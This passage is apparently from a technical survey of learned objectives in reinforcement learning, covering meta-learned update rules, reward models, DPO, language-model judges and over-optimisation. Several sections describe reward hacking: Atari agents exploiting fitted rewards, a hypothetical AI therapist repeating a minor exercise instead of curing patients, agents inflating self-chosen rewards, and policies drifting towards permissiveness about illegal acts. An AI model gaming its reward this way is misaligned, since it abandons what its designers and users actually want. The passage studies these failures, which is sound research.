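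In a toy version, an agent has one weight, w, and earns a reward of 4 − (w − 2)². The rule consists of a single target, t, and each update moves w halfway towards it. With w at 0 and t at 1, one update takes w to 0.5 and the reward to 1.75. At that point, the reward rises by 3 per unit of w, and w rises by 0.5 per unit of t, so the meta-gradient is 1.5. With a step size of 0.4, the outer loop raises t to 1.6 and leaves the reward formula unchanged. A fresh agent that starts at 0 now reaches 0.8 after one update and earns 2.56.

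The toy example also shows the risk of judging a rule over too short a period. If the outer loop evaluates the rule after only one update, the best target is 4, because half of 4 is the ideal weight of 2. An agent that kept following this rule would end up near w = 4 and receive almost no reward. DiscoRL's meta-network is much more flexible and can change its targets as the agent improves, but people still chose how many updates the outer loop covers.

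Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, on those games plus two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Disco103's network is small, with 754,778 parameters according to *disco-103*, Asystemoffields's public copy of its weights. But discovering the rule took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. This interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results, beat the published scores of rules that people had designed. The agents started from scratch, but the Disco57 rule had been developed on the same games, so the score is a little like one on training data.

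Its results in new environments are better evidence. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, was competitive on the survival game Crafter, and came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 contest for the dungeon game NetHack without game-specific hints. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best published result on the puzzle game Sokoban. Disco103's ProcGen scores don't count as transfer, because ProcGen was part of its discovery set.

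The advantage may not hold in every setting. Gaspard trained small agents on six games, including four Atari games, with far less experience than in the original tests. On the Atari games, the agents received the console's memory contents instead of images. Disco103 had higher average scores than the deep Q-network on two Atari games, Qbert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), and lower averages on the other four games. With five agents per game and widely varying scores, the Seaquest difference could be due to chance. The original evidence also comes mostly from games with a limited set of actions, so it is weak evidence of how Disco103 would perform on robots.

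In the terms used here, DiscoRL's meta-network is a learned objective for each agent's updates, not a learned reward. The rewards come from the games. In the inner loop, the meta-network takes these rewards as input, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that agents earn more of them. A better update rule can help an agent find a good policy, but it doesn't change which policy earns the most reward.

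Once discovery is over, users can freeze the meta-network's weights and train new agents with it. The rule still isn't completely static, because its internal memory changes with each update. Luo tested the memory's effect by multiplying all rewards in a simple catching game by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, which doesn't change the best way to play. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained agents well across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it worked only for factors from 1 to 1,000. Calling a learned objective "frozen" can therefore be ambiguous unless it's clear whether the memory is frozen as well as the weights.

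### Goals that depend on the agent's own estimates

In DiscoRL, the makers of the games decide what the agent should pursue. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an agent could choose its own goals. A subjective function is a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's features, so two agents in the same situation can favour different goals.

In Gershman's framework, choosing a goal g means choosing a reward function that gives 1 in state g and 0 in every other state. The agent alternates between selecting a goal and pursuing it. If it selected whichever goal had the highest expected return, it would keep returning to the nearest one it could reach. Gershman proposes that it select for expected prediction error instead, which is the discounted sum of the TD errors it will encounter:

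U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

In this sum, every value estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. What remains is the expected return minus the first estimate:

U = V − V̂

Here V is the true value and V̂ is the agent's estimate, which has to stay frozen, or change slowly, while the errors accumulate. In the two-state chain from earlier, the estimates after two episodes were 0.225 for A and 0.75 for B. With these estimates frozen, the next TD errors are 0.45 and 0.25. Their discounted sum is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.675, which equals the true value of A minus its estimate, 0.9 − 0.225.

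An agent that maximises U therefore seeks goals that will turn out better than it expects. Once it has learned to reach a goal reliably, V̂ equals V and the goal loses its appeal. Gershman also gives a weighted version, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α runs from 0 to 1 and a higher α puts more weight on value itself. These invented figures show how the choices differ:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U | Weighted, α = 0.2 |
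|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Easier than the agent expects | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Harder than the agent expects | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Impossible, and known to be | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximised value would choose the mastered goal, but an agent using either version of Gershman's function would choose the goal that is easier than expected. Once the agent has mastered that goal too, that goal's weighted score drops to 0.12, and the agent prefers the goal worth 0.18.

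The agent doesn't know V. If it did, it could use V as its estimate, and U would be zero for every goal. It therefore needs a separate way to predict which goals will go better than expected, such as tracking which kinds have recently done so. Gershman says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

Some evidence from psychology fits the idea. In experiments by Chu and Schulz that Gershman describes, most children told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, while those invited to play a game to get a pencil tended to jump for a higher one. People also tend to prefer tasks at which they are improving. But these findings also fit other theories of curiosity, including ones in which any reduction in error is rewarding, so they don't support V − V̂ over the alternatives.

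### Does expected prediction error resist self-deception?

An agent that can choose its own rewards might assign a high reward to every state. Gershman argues that expected prediction error makes this hard. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the true value of every state is 10. An agent with an estimate of 0 would at first have a U of 10, but its estimate would soon rise to 10 and U would fall to zero. The agent could try to keep its estimates low by learning slowly, but then it would be worse at reaching its goals, and V would fall.

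Each reply works against one trick at a time, but an agent that could combine the tricks would get around both replies. If every state gives a reward, the agent needs no skill to collect it, so refusing to learn no longer lowers V. If the agent keeps its estimate at 0, U stays at 10 forever. The weighted version is vulnerable even if the agent learns. When the estimates are perfect, it reduces to αV, so an agent with an α of 0.2 would still get 2 from a world where every state gives a reward, and more if it made the rewards larger. Gershman suggests in a footnote that people may differ in α, and so in how easily they fall for this kind of self-deception.

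In the formal model, the agent can't do these things because it can only pick a single goal state worth 1 and doesn't control how it learns. The agent's behaviour depends largely on these restrictions, which the designer wrote.

Gershman's function is also not a learned objective in the sense used here, because the designers write the formula V − V̂ and it doesn't change. The goals it selects change because V̂ changes as the agent learns, much as a TD target moves under a fixed reward. These goals are also not mesa-objectives in the usual sense, since the designers deliberately built the mechanism that selects them.

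### The regress argument

If designers can learn a reward, a loss or a whole update rule, it may seem that they could eventually learn everything and no longer have to specify an objective. There is a simple argument against this:

1. Designers set the parameters of a learned objective by minimising some other loss on some data.
2. People either wrote that loss or learned it.
3. If they learned it, the first premise applies to that loss too.
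4. The chain can't go on forever, because designers build only finitely many levels.

It follows that at least one written criterion remains at the top, and that people had to choose the data at each level.

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using policy gradients when there are good examples to imitate but no reward. An inner loop trains a model to earn a reward, and an outer loop adjusts the reward so that the trained model gives the examples a high probability. In the simplest case, the reward for predicting ŷ when the answer is y is −u(ŷ − y)², and the outer loop chooses u. The model also gets a bonus for spreading out its predictions, equal to λ times their entropy.

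For predictions that follow a bell curve, the inner loop settles on a variance of λ/(2u). The examples are most probable when this variance equals that of the noise in the data, σ², so the best u is λ/(2σ²). The penalty for a miss should therefore be smaller when the data are noisier. If λ is 1 and the noise variance is 4, the best u is 0.125. If u were 0.25, the model's predictions would have a variance of only 2, and its logarithmic loss would be 2.27 instead of 2.11.

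The reward is learned, but the criterion for judging it is the familiar logarithmic loss. This criterion has to come from outside the reward. If the outer loop instead tried to raise the learned reward itself, it would shrink u towards zero, because doing so would remove the penalty for every error. Gershman similarly observes that researchers typically tie learned losses to an objective measure of task performance to rule out empty solutions, such as giving every output the maximum reward.

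The other examples have the same structure. For DiscoRL, the criterion is the agents' return and the data come from the chosen games. For a discriminator, the criterion is again the logarithmic loss, and the designers supply the real examples. The two networks in an adversarial pair depend on each other, but designers write the discriminator's loss, so the dependence isn't entirely circular. If designers fitted two judges only to agree with each other, the dependence would be closer to circular, but agreement would still be a written criterion. It would also be a poor one, because two judges that give everything the top score satisfy it perfectly.

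The first premise needs revising, but the argument holds if the premise refers to "a loss, a score or an update procedure". Temporal-difference (TD) learning fits a value function, but its update is not generally the gradient of any loss. Designers may also search without gradients, though they still need a score to decide which candidates to keep. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to learn an algorithm, including evolution and language models that propose code.

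Gershman's proposal is a harder test, because no outside task determines what the agent pursues. The regress still ends, and quickly, because V − V̂ is a written formula. The designers also have to write the set of possible goals, the discount factor and the method for updating V̂. But the formula contains almost nothing about what anyone wants the agent to achieve, so two agents with the same formula and different experience could pursue entirely different goals. The argument shows only that a written criterion exists, and the existence of one gives designers much less control than it may appear to.

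Ongoing human feedback makes the second premise harder to defend. Suppose developers collect new judgements every month and refit a reward model. In the first month 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, and in the second only 40% do. The logarithmic loss function stays the same, but the prediction that minimises it moves from 0.7 to 0.4. If the developers pool equal numbers of judgements from both months, they get 0.55, which matches neither month. They have to decide how quickly to discard old judgements, as well as whom to ask, which outputs to ask about and what instructions to give.

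People can revise those decisions too. They may look at the system's answers, dislike them and change the instructions without using any formula. So "written or learned" leaves out a third possibility, that someone judges the result directly. A broader conclusion is that every chain of learned objectives ends in something people supply, which may be a formula, a set of data or a judgement they make on the spot. This conclusion is harder to dispute but weaker, because it doesn't imply that anyone could have written down in advance what the people giving feedback want.

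### What learning an objective changes

A learned objective gets much of its specification from data and fitting rather than from a formula. This is useful when people can recognise what they want but can't define it. Nobody has a good formula for politeness, but most people can say which of two replies is more polite.

Whether an objective is fixed or learned also affects where mistakes occur and how designers find them. A designer who writes a reward for short answers can see from the formula that a one-word reply will score well. With a fitted function, the designer has to examine the data behind it and test it on new outputs. The hospital software that used spending as its label was an ordinary risk model, but a learned objective can have the same problem, and inspecting the fitting loss wouldn't reveal it. Mistakes in a fitted function also take longer to correct, because designers can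 edit a formula in a minute, but a fitted function may need new data and another round of training, which can change the scores of other outputs.

The fitted function also has the three kinds of shortfall that Maier and colleagues list for any trained model, and a system trained against it adds shortfalls of its own. With a written reward, designers face only the trained system's shortfalls and the gap between the formula and what they wanted.

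Learning an objective doesn't close the gap between the objective and what designers want. Even a function that perfectly predicted every rater's choices would reproduce their mistakes, which can include preferring a confident answer that is wrong. Designers still have to decide whose judgement to use and what to do when people disagree.

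## Reward models: objectives fitted to human judgement

Reward models rely on people's ability to compare results that they couldn't score by formula. Christiano and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats it. People can pick the better of two plates of scrambled egg, and designers can fit a reward to choices like this.

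The idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. This method starts with behaviour, usually an expert's, and infers a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

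The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view, dislike hills or want to avoid traffic. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also point out that a demonstrator has to know how to do the task, and that a system which only imitates can't do much better than the demonstrator. Comparing results is easier than demonstrating a task. In the method that Christiano and colleagues popularised, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one, and the agent then trains on a reward fitted to those choices. But each choice carries very little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate the total at a few hundred bits per hour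 of a person's time.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and predicts choices from the difference between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Designers fit the scores with the logarithmic loss. If *a* scores 1 point more than *b*, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer *a*. The loss is 0.313 if the person chose *a* and 1.313 if they chose *b*.

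This is the logistic loss from classification, with the score gap as the margin. It is strictly proper, so if 73% of people prefer a, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 1. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that developers of language models usually add a small layer to an existing model so that it outputs one number after the last token of an answer. They typically go through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.

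The formula assumes that all outputs lie on a single scale. If people prefer a to b 73% of the time, and b to c 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The scores of a and c then differ by about 2, so the model has to predict that people will prefer a to c 88% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern, for instance if some people care most about accuracy and others about tone, and the fitted scores are then a compromise.

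### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, which depends only on the difference between them. With language models, people compare answers to the same prompt, so developers could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. This doesn't matter when the aim is to find the best answer to each prompt.

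Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so human comparisons of the clips can't rule it out. But in a game that can end, the extra point per step gives the agent a reason to keep playing instead of finishing. Ibarz and colleagues removed this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from their agents.

The gap between two scores depends on how often people disagree. When everyone prefers a, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.007 at a gap of 5 to even less at a gap of 10, so no gap is best. Ibarz and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's outputs every 100,000 steps. They also assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss on any single label to about 3, so a few mistakes can't distort the scores much.

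A consistent judge's labels also don't show how much better one output is than another. If a judge always picks the clip with more points, 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn the difference only from other comparisons with clips in between. Some developers ask people how strongly they prefer an answer and require a larger gap between the model's scores when the preference is stronger. Lambert reports that Meta did this for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew.

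### Training against the fitted score

Once developers have a reward model, they can train a policy on its scores with policy gradients. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it was before this stage of training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, give the standard form, in which the policy's reward for output y is

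r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference. This is the opposite direction from pretraining, so the policy incurs only a small penalty for dropping outputs that the reference model produces, but a very large one for producing outputs that the reference model almost never would. This is useful because a reward model's scores are least reliable for outputs unlike those that people compared, and training too hard on those scores leads to over-optimisation.

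The best policy has a simple formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy, π*, is the best one because the objective can be rewritten as β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the second is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when π = π*.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a worse one 90% of the time, and the good answer scores 1 point more. The best policy depends heavily on β:

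| β | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If retraining a reward model widens the gaps between scores, the resulting policy will therefore be more extreme, even if the ranking of the answers is the same. Adding a constant to every score has no effect, because dividing by Z cancels it.

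### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed in 2023 that developers can use this formula in reverse. If π* is the best policy for some reward, the reward must be

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference model:

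−ln σ(β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π_ref(b)))

Here a is the answer the person chose and b is the one they rejected. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. In the example with β = 1, the policy that gives the better answer a probability of 23% has multiplied that answer's probability by 2.3 and the other's by 0.85. The logarithms of those factors differ by 1, which is the score gap from before.

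Lambert explains in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same goal as training with a reward model and a KL penalty, but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Manning's *Direct-alignment algorithms*, a chapter of the 2026 edition of the same book, adds that DPO uses the same data and less computing power. DPO made this kind of training practical for many groups that had struggled to reproduce the older method. Even so, Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that it took until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked. By Lambert's account, excitement about new versions of DPO peaked in 2024, and much of it had moved to reinforcement learning by 2025.

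DPO is simpler, but in its basic form it learns only from answers that people have already compared, whereas a reward model can score new answers that the policy produces during training. DPO is also not a learned objective in the sense used here, because its loss is a written formula with human judgements as data, and no fitted function grades the policy. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose, so any mistake in that model affects DPO too.

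### Judges with written principles

Collecting human comparisons is expensive, so many developers now have a language model do the judging. They give it the prompt, one or more answers and a set of written principles. Lambert reproduces a well-known example, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore the answers' length and order. Developers can use the resulting choices to fit a reward model or use the judge's scores directly as rewards. Chen and colleagues describe both fitted reward models and language-model judges as typical sources of reward in 2026. Lambert notes that judges tend to do worse than dedicated reward models on tests of how well they predict preferences.

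A rubric is more specific than a list of principles. In the rubrics that Chen and colleagues use, each objective has five score bands, each with a description, and the judge also sees example answers before it gives a score from 1 to 10. Developers can then combine several objectives with weights. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5, brevity 0.3 and tone 0.2, a summary that scores 8, 6 and 9 gets 7.6 overall. Another that scores 6, 10 and 10 gets 8.0, so training will favour the less accurate summary. The weights are visible and easy to change, unlike the trade-offs inside a fitted reward model. But the judge may not apply the rubric as developers intended, just as the models that were told the penalty for wrong answers often ignored it.

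Some reward models learn from correctness instead of preference. A process reward model learns from people's marks for each step of the reasoning. An outcome reward model learns from solutions marked right or wrong, and estimates at each token how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer. This estimate is close to a value function, since it predicts the eventual outcome. People who compare clips or answers may also be predicting outcomes, even though no one asked them to.

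### When people's choices reflect the future

A reward model fitted to human choices can reward means as if they were ends, because people often choose things for the results they expect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A helpful assistant would cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

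They call this conflation. A fitted reward conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − d) × true reward + d × value,

where d, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. Value here is the optimal value function, measured relative to the long-run average reward.

The main example has three states. From the common state, an agent that tries to move reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. In the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the terminal state, which always leads back to the common state. The table gives figures for ε = 0.01 and a terminal reward, M, of 100.

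| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.06 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.03 |

The instrumental state gives a reward of −1, but its value is nearly as high as the terminal state's because the terminal state is only one step away. The best policy is to move at every step. The agent then spends about 98% of its time in the common state and 1% in each of the others, for an average reward of 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

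If the fitted reward is right except that it gives the instrumental state M/20, or 5, instead of −1, staying there earns 5 per step and always moving earns only 1.03. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will therefore adopt the worst possible policy. The error has this effect only because the terminal state is so hard to get back to. Always moving would still be the better choice under the same fitted reward if ε exceeded 1/19; at ε = 1/15, for example, it would earn 6.2 per step.

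Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, for any minimum degree of conflation d, however small, every policy that maximises the average fitted reward has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof works when ε is below d/3 and M is above 9/d², so for a d of 5% it needs an ε below 0.017 and an M above 3,600. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since a d of just over 2% is enough when M is 100 and ε is 0.01.

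### How standard fitting produces the mistake

Marklund and colleagues assume that people score a clip by adding up the rewards in it and the value of the state where it ends. The standard method assumes that people count only the rewards in the clip, so if Marklund and colleagues are right, the reward it fits would conflate reward with value.

When people compare pairs of one-step clips that start in the same state, the reward for that state cancels, so their choices depend only on the values of the two end states. The standard method has no term for value, so it treats the difference in value as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation (d = 1). Under this reward, the agent in the example would earn 97.06 per step for staying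 in the instrumental state and 1.92 for always moving. It then adopts the worst policy for any ε between 0 and 1, as long as M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

The people in this proof understand the environment perfectly and want the right thing. The failure comes entirely from a wrong assumption about how they choose, so more data or more careful annotators wouldn't help. With longer clips, the standard method recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe failures there too, but don't prove it.

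How much this matters outside the example depends on the environment. Marklund and colleagues consider it dangerous when the agent can't often return to high-reward states but can stay in, or keep returning to, states with high value and low reward. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a useful early step, so therapists who compare transcripts would tend to prefer sessions that achieve it. But a cured patient stops coming, so a system trained on those preferences could get more fitted reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that real fitted rewards are unlikely to match their exact definition of conflation.

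Rewarding progress can make learning much faster, and Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to do it without changing which policy is best. Roughly, the designer rewards the agent for the change in estimated value from one state to the next, instead of for being in a valuable state. An agent that stays in the instrumental state then gets no bonus, because the estimated value hasn't changed.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

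Marklund and colleagues take their main real example from Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent can easily climb the ladder repeatedly, but it can't return to the goal once it has completed the level. One agent, trained on a fitted reward, climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

This behaviour looks like the three-state example, but the cause may be different. The agent trained against a frozen reward model whose labels apparently came from a program that compared the clips' actual game scores, so the labelling involved no foresight. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the behaviour to imprecise timing. Their clips lasted 1.7 seconds, and each label applies to a whole clip, so a model can assign some of the reward for a key to the moments just before the agent picks it up. The case shows that an agent can get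 stuck on a step towards the goal, but it is weak evidence that human foresight was responsible.

In the runs with human annotators, the annotators were told to judge only the outcomes visible in the clips, but in Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The fitted reward then sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Beamrider, however, human labels led to better scores than labels generated by a program, probably because people rewarded useful intermediate steps.

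### Fitting goals and expectations separately

If people's choices depend on both reward and value, designers can fit both. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose this formula for the score of a clip:

score = sum of r over the clip + V(final state)

The probability of a choice is again σ of the difference between two scores. Designers fit r and V together, then train the agent on r alone. V only has to describe what the person expects, which may be wrong.

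Some comparisons separate r from V. In the three-state example, one clip might go from the common state through the instrumental state to the terminal state, while another starts in the instrumental state, stays there for a step and then moves to the terminal state. Both clips end in the same state, so V cancels. The rewards before the end add up to −1 in the first clip and −2 in the second, so people prefer the first 73% of the time. Fitting r to these preferences can then show that the instrumental state's reward is 1 point lower than the common state's.

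Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if a reward function can express the person's preferences between complete futures, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The starting point must also stop mattering in the long run in that imagined future. Under these conditions, some pair of r and V reproduces the person's preferences between clips, and the r in any such pair expresses what the person wants.

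They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so gave high values to all the corners. The two people's choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was slower when value had a larger influence on choices, and faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same square.

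The method is safer than the standard one if designers don't know how people choose. If people ignore the future, the fitted V is zero everywhere and r is still right, whereas the standard method fails if people look ahead. Knox and colleagues proposed a third possibility, that people judge each action by how it compares with the best available one. If people do that and are also mistaken about the environment, none of the methods reliably recovers their goals.

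The test is also easy, because the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes. The theory requires that r depend only on what the person can see. Marklund and colleagues warn in the later paper that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult in practice. In the three-state example, with M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a fitted reward that is 97% true reward and 3% value still leads to the worst policy.

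### Looking for what a reward model favours

Developers can't determine a reward model's preferences by inspecting its parameters, so researchers have tried to infer them from its scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied two versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version was trained on three datasets, and the later one on those three plus a popular Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons for teaching helpfulness and harmlessness.

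They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features, such as whether it was harmless, eloquent or positive in tone. Then they used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same, an amount they call the feature imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but stayed positive, even though eloquence wasn't one of the aims.

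They also measured alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the model gives a higher score to the answer that people rejected. It was 43% for the earlier version and 26% for the later one. This table shows how the pairs changed, and how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice when it rated the two answers differently for helpfulness or harmlessness.

| Did the model's scores match the human choice? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice |
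|---|---|---|
| In both versions | 48% | 86% |
| Only in the later version | 26% | 74% |
| Only in the earlier version | 8% | 47% |
| In neither version | 18% | 34% |

A resistance of 26% may reflect errors in the human choices rather than a serious failure of the reward model. If every pair had a true gap of 1, people would choose the worse answer 27% of the time, and a perfect reward model would disagree with all of those choices. The last row of the table fits this explanation, as do GPT-4 Turbo's labels, which showed no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness for 73% of pairs. But the study can't rule out that the two models make the same errors about what is helpful.

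Revel and colleagues found clearer evidence of a flaw when they had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The share of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. When the preferred answer became less positive in tone, the odds of a new mismatch rose by 13%. The effect is small, but tone alone shouldn't matter. The study's other weaknesses are that different language models sometimes label the features differently, and that the researchers had to choose the features in advance, so the regression can't detect a preference for anything they didn't think to label.

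Obj-Disco, which Chen and colleagues introduced at the ICML conference in 2026, tries to avoid choosing the features in advance. It needs copies of a policy saved at several points during training. A language model compares the copies' answers to the same prompts and proposes objectives in plain English, such as "increase response length and verbosity", to describe how the answers changed. The method keeps the proposal that best explains the part of the reward not yet accounted for. It then checks that several language-model judges score the objective consistently and that the policy's score on it follows a smooth trend. After a few rounds, the method produces a short list of objectives with weights.

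To test a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the weighted objectives and divided its average score under the original reward by that of the original policy. Obj-Disco was the only method they tried that consistently got above 90%. This is a ratio of rewards, so it doesn't mean that the list explains 90% of what the reward model does. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. If the two policies average 4.5 and 5, it is 90%, but adding 100 to every score would raise it to 99.5% without changing any preference. The comparison with other methods is more informative, and so is a test with people. Participants saw an answer from the original policy and picked the answer most similar to it. They chose the Obj-Disco policy's answer 36% of the time, the best rival method's 27% and the untrained model's 21%.

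Obj-Disco found that training on a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness would "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts", as well as lead to more specific advice and longer answers. It found at least one harmful objective in 59% of 34 runs. Checking 15 objectives chosen in advance found one 44% of the time, and asking a language model to list objectives in one go never found a harmful one.

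This also means that a single run would miss the problem about two times in five. Different runs can also give quite different lists. One found the growing permissiveness about illegal acts, while another found that the policy came to endorse illegal or harmful activities slightly less and to use more biased language. Chen and colleagues list other limits, including the amount of computing required, possible bias in the judges and the need for saved copies of the policy, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Because the method relies on changes in one policy, it can also miss preferences that the policy never had a chance to exploit. A developer could use it to list suspected problems, then write test answers to check each one directly against the reward model.

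## What happens when fixed and learned rewards are optimised hard

A slightly wrong reward can still improve a system if it isn't optimised too hard. With stronger optimisation, the system finds outputs that score well but are bad. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy so far that the intended goal gets worse, and reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. Both happen with fixed and learned rewards, though partly for different reasons.

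### Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for people

To find where over-optimisation begins, researchers have to know how good each output really is, but collecting enough human judgements would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

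The researchers optimised using reinforcement learning with policy gradients and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This changes the distribution of answers without changing the model's parameters. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original model's is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

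With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. A higher α means faster gains at the start, and a higher β means they fade sooner.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve has a slope of α − β ln d − β, which reaches zero at the peak, d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The table uses invented constants, with α = 1 for both methods and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

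| KL divergence | d | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.58 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 0.46 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.78 |

In this example, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 answers per prompt and loses its whole gain only at about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning can keep moving away from the original model for as long as it runs, and it loses its whole gain at a divergence of 148. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the reinforcement learning peak from a divergence of 20 to 7.4 and cuts the gain there from 1.79 to 1.36.

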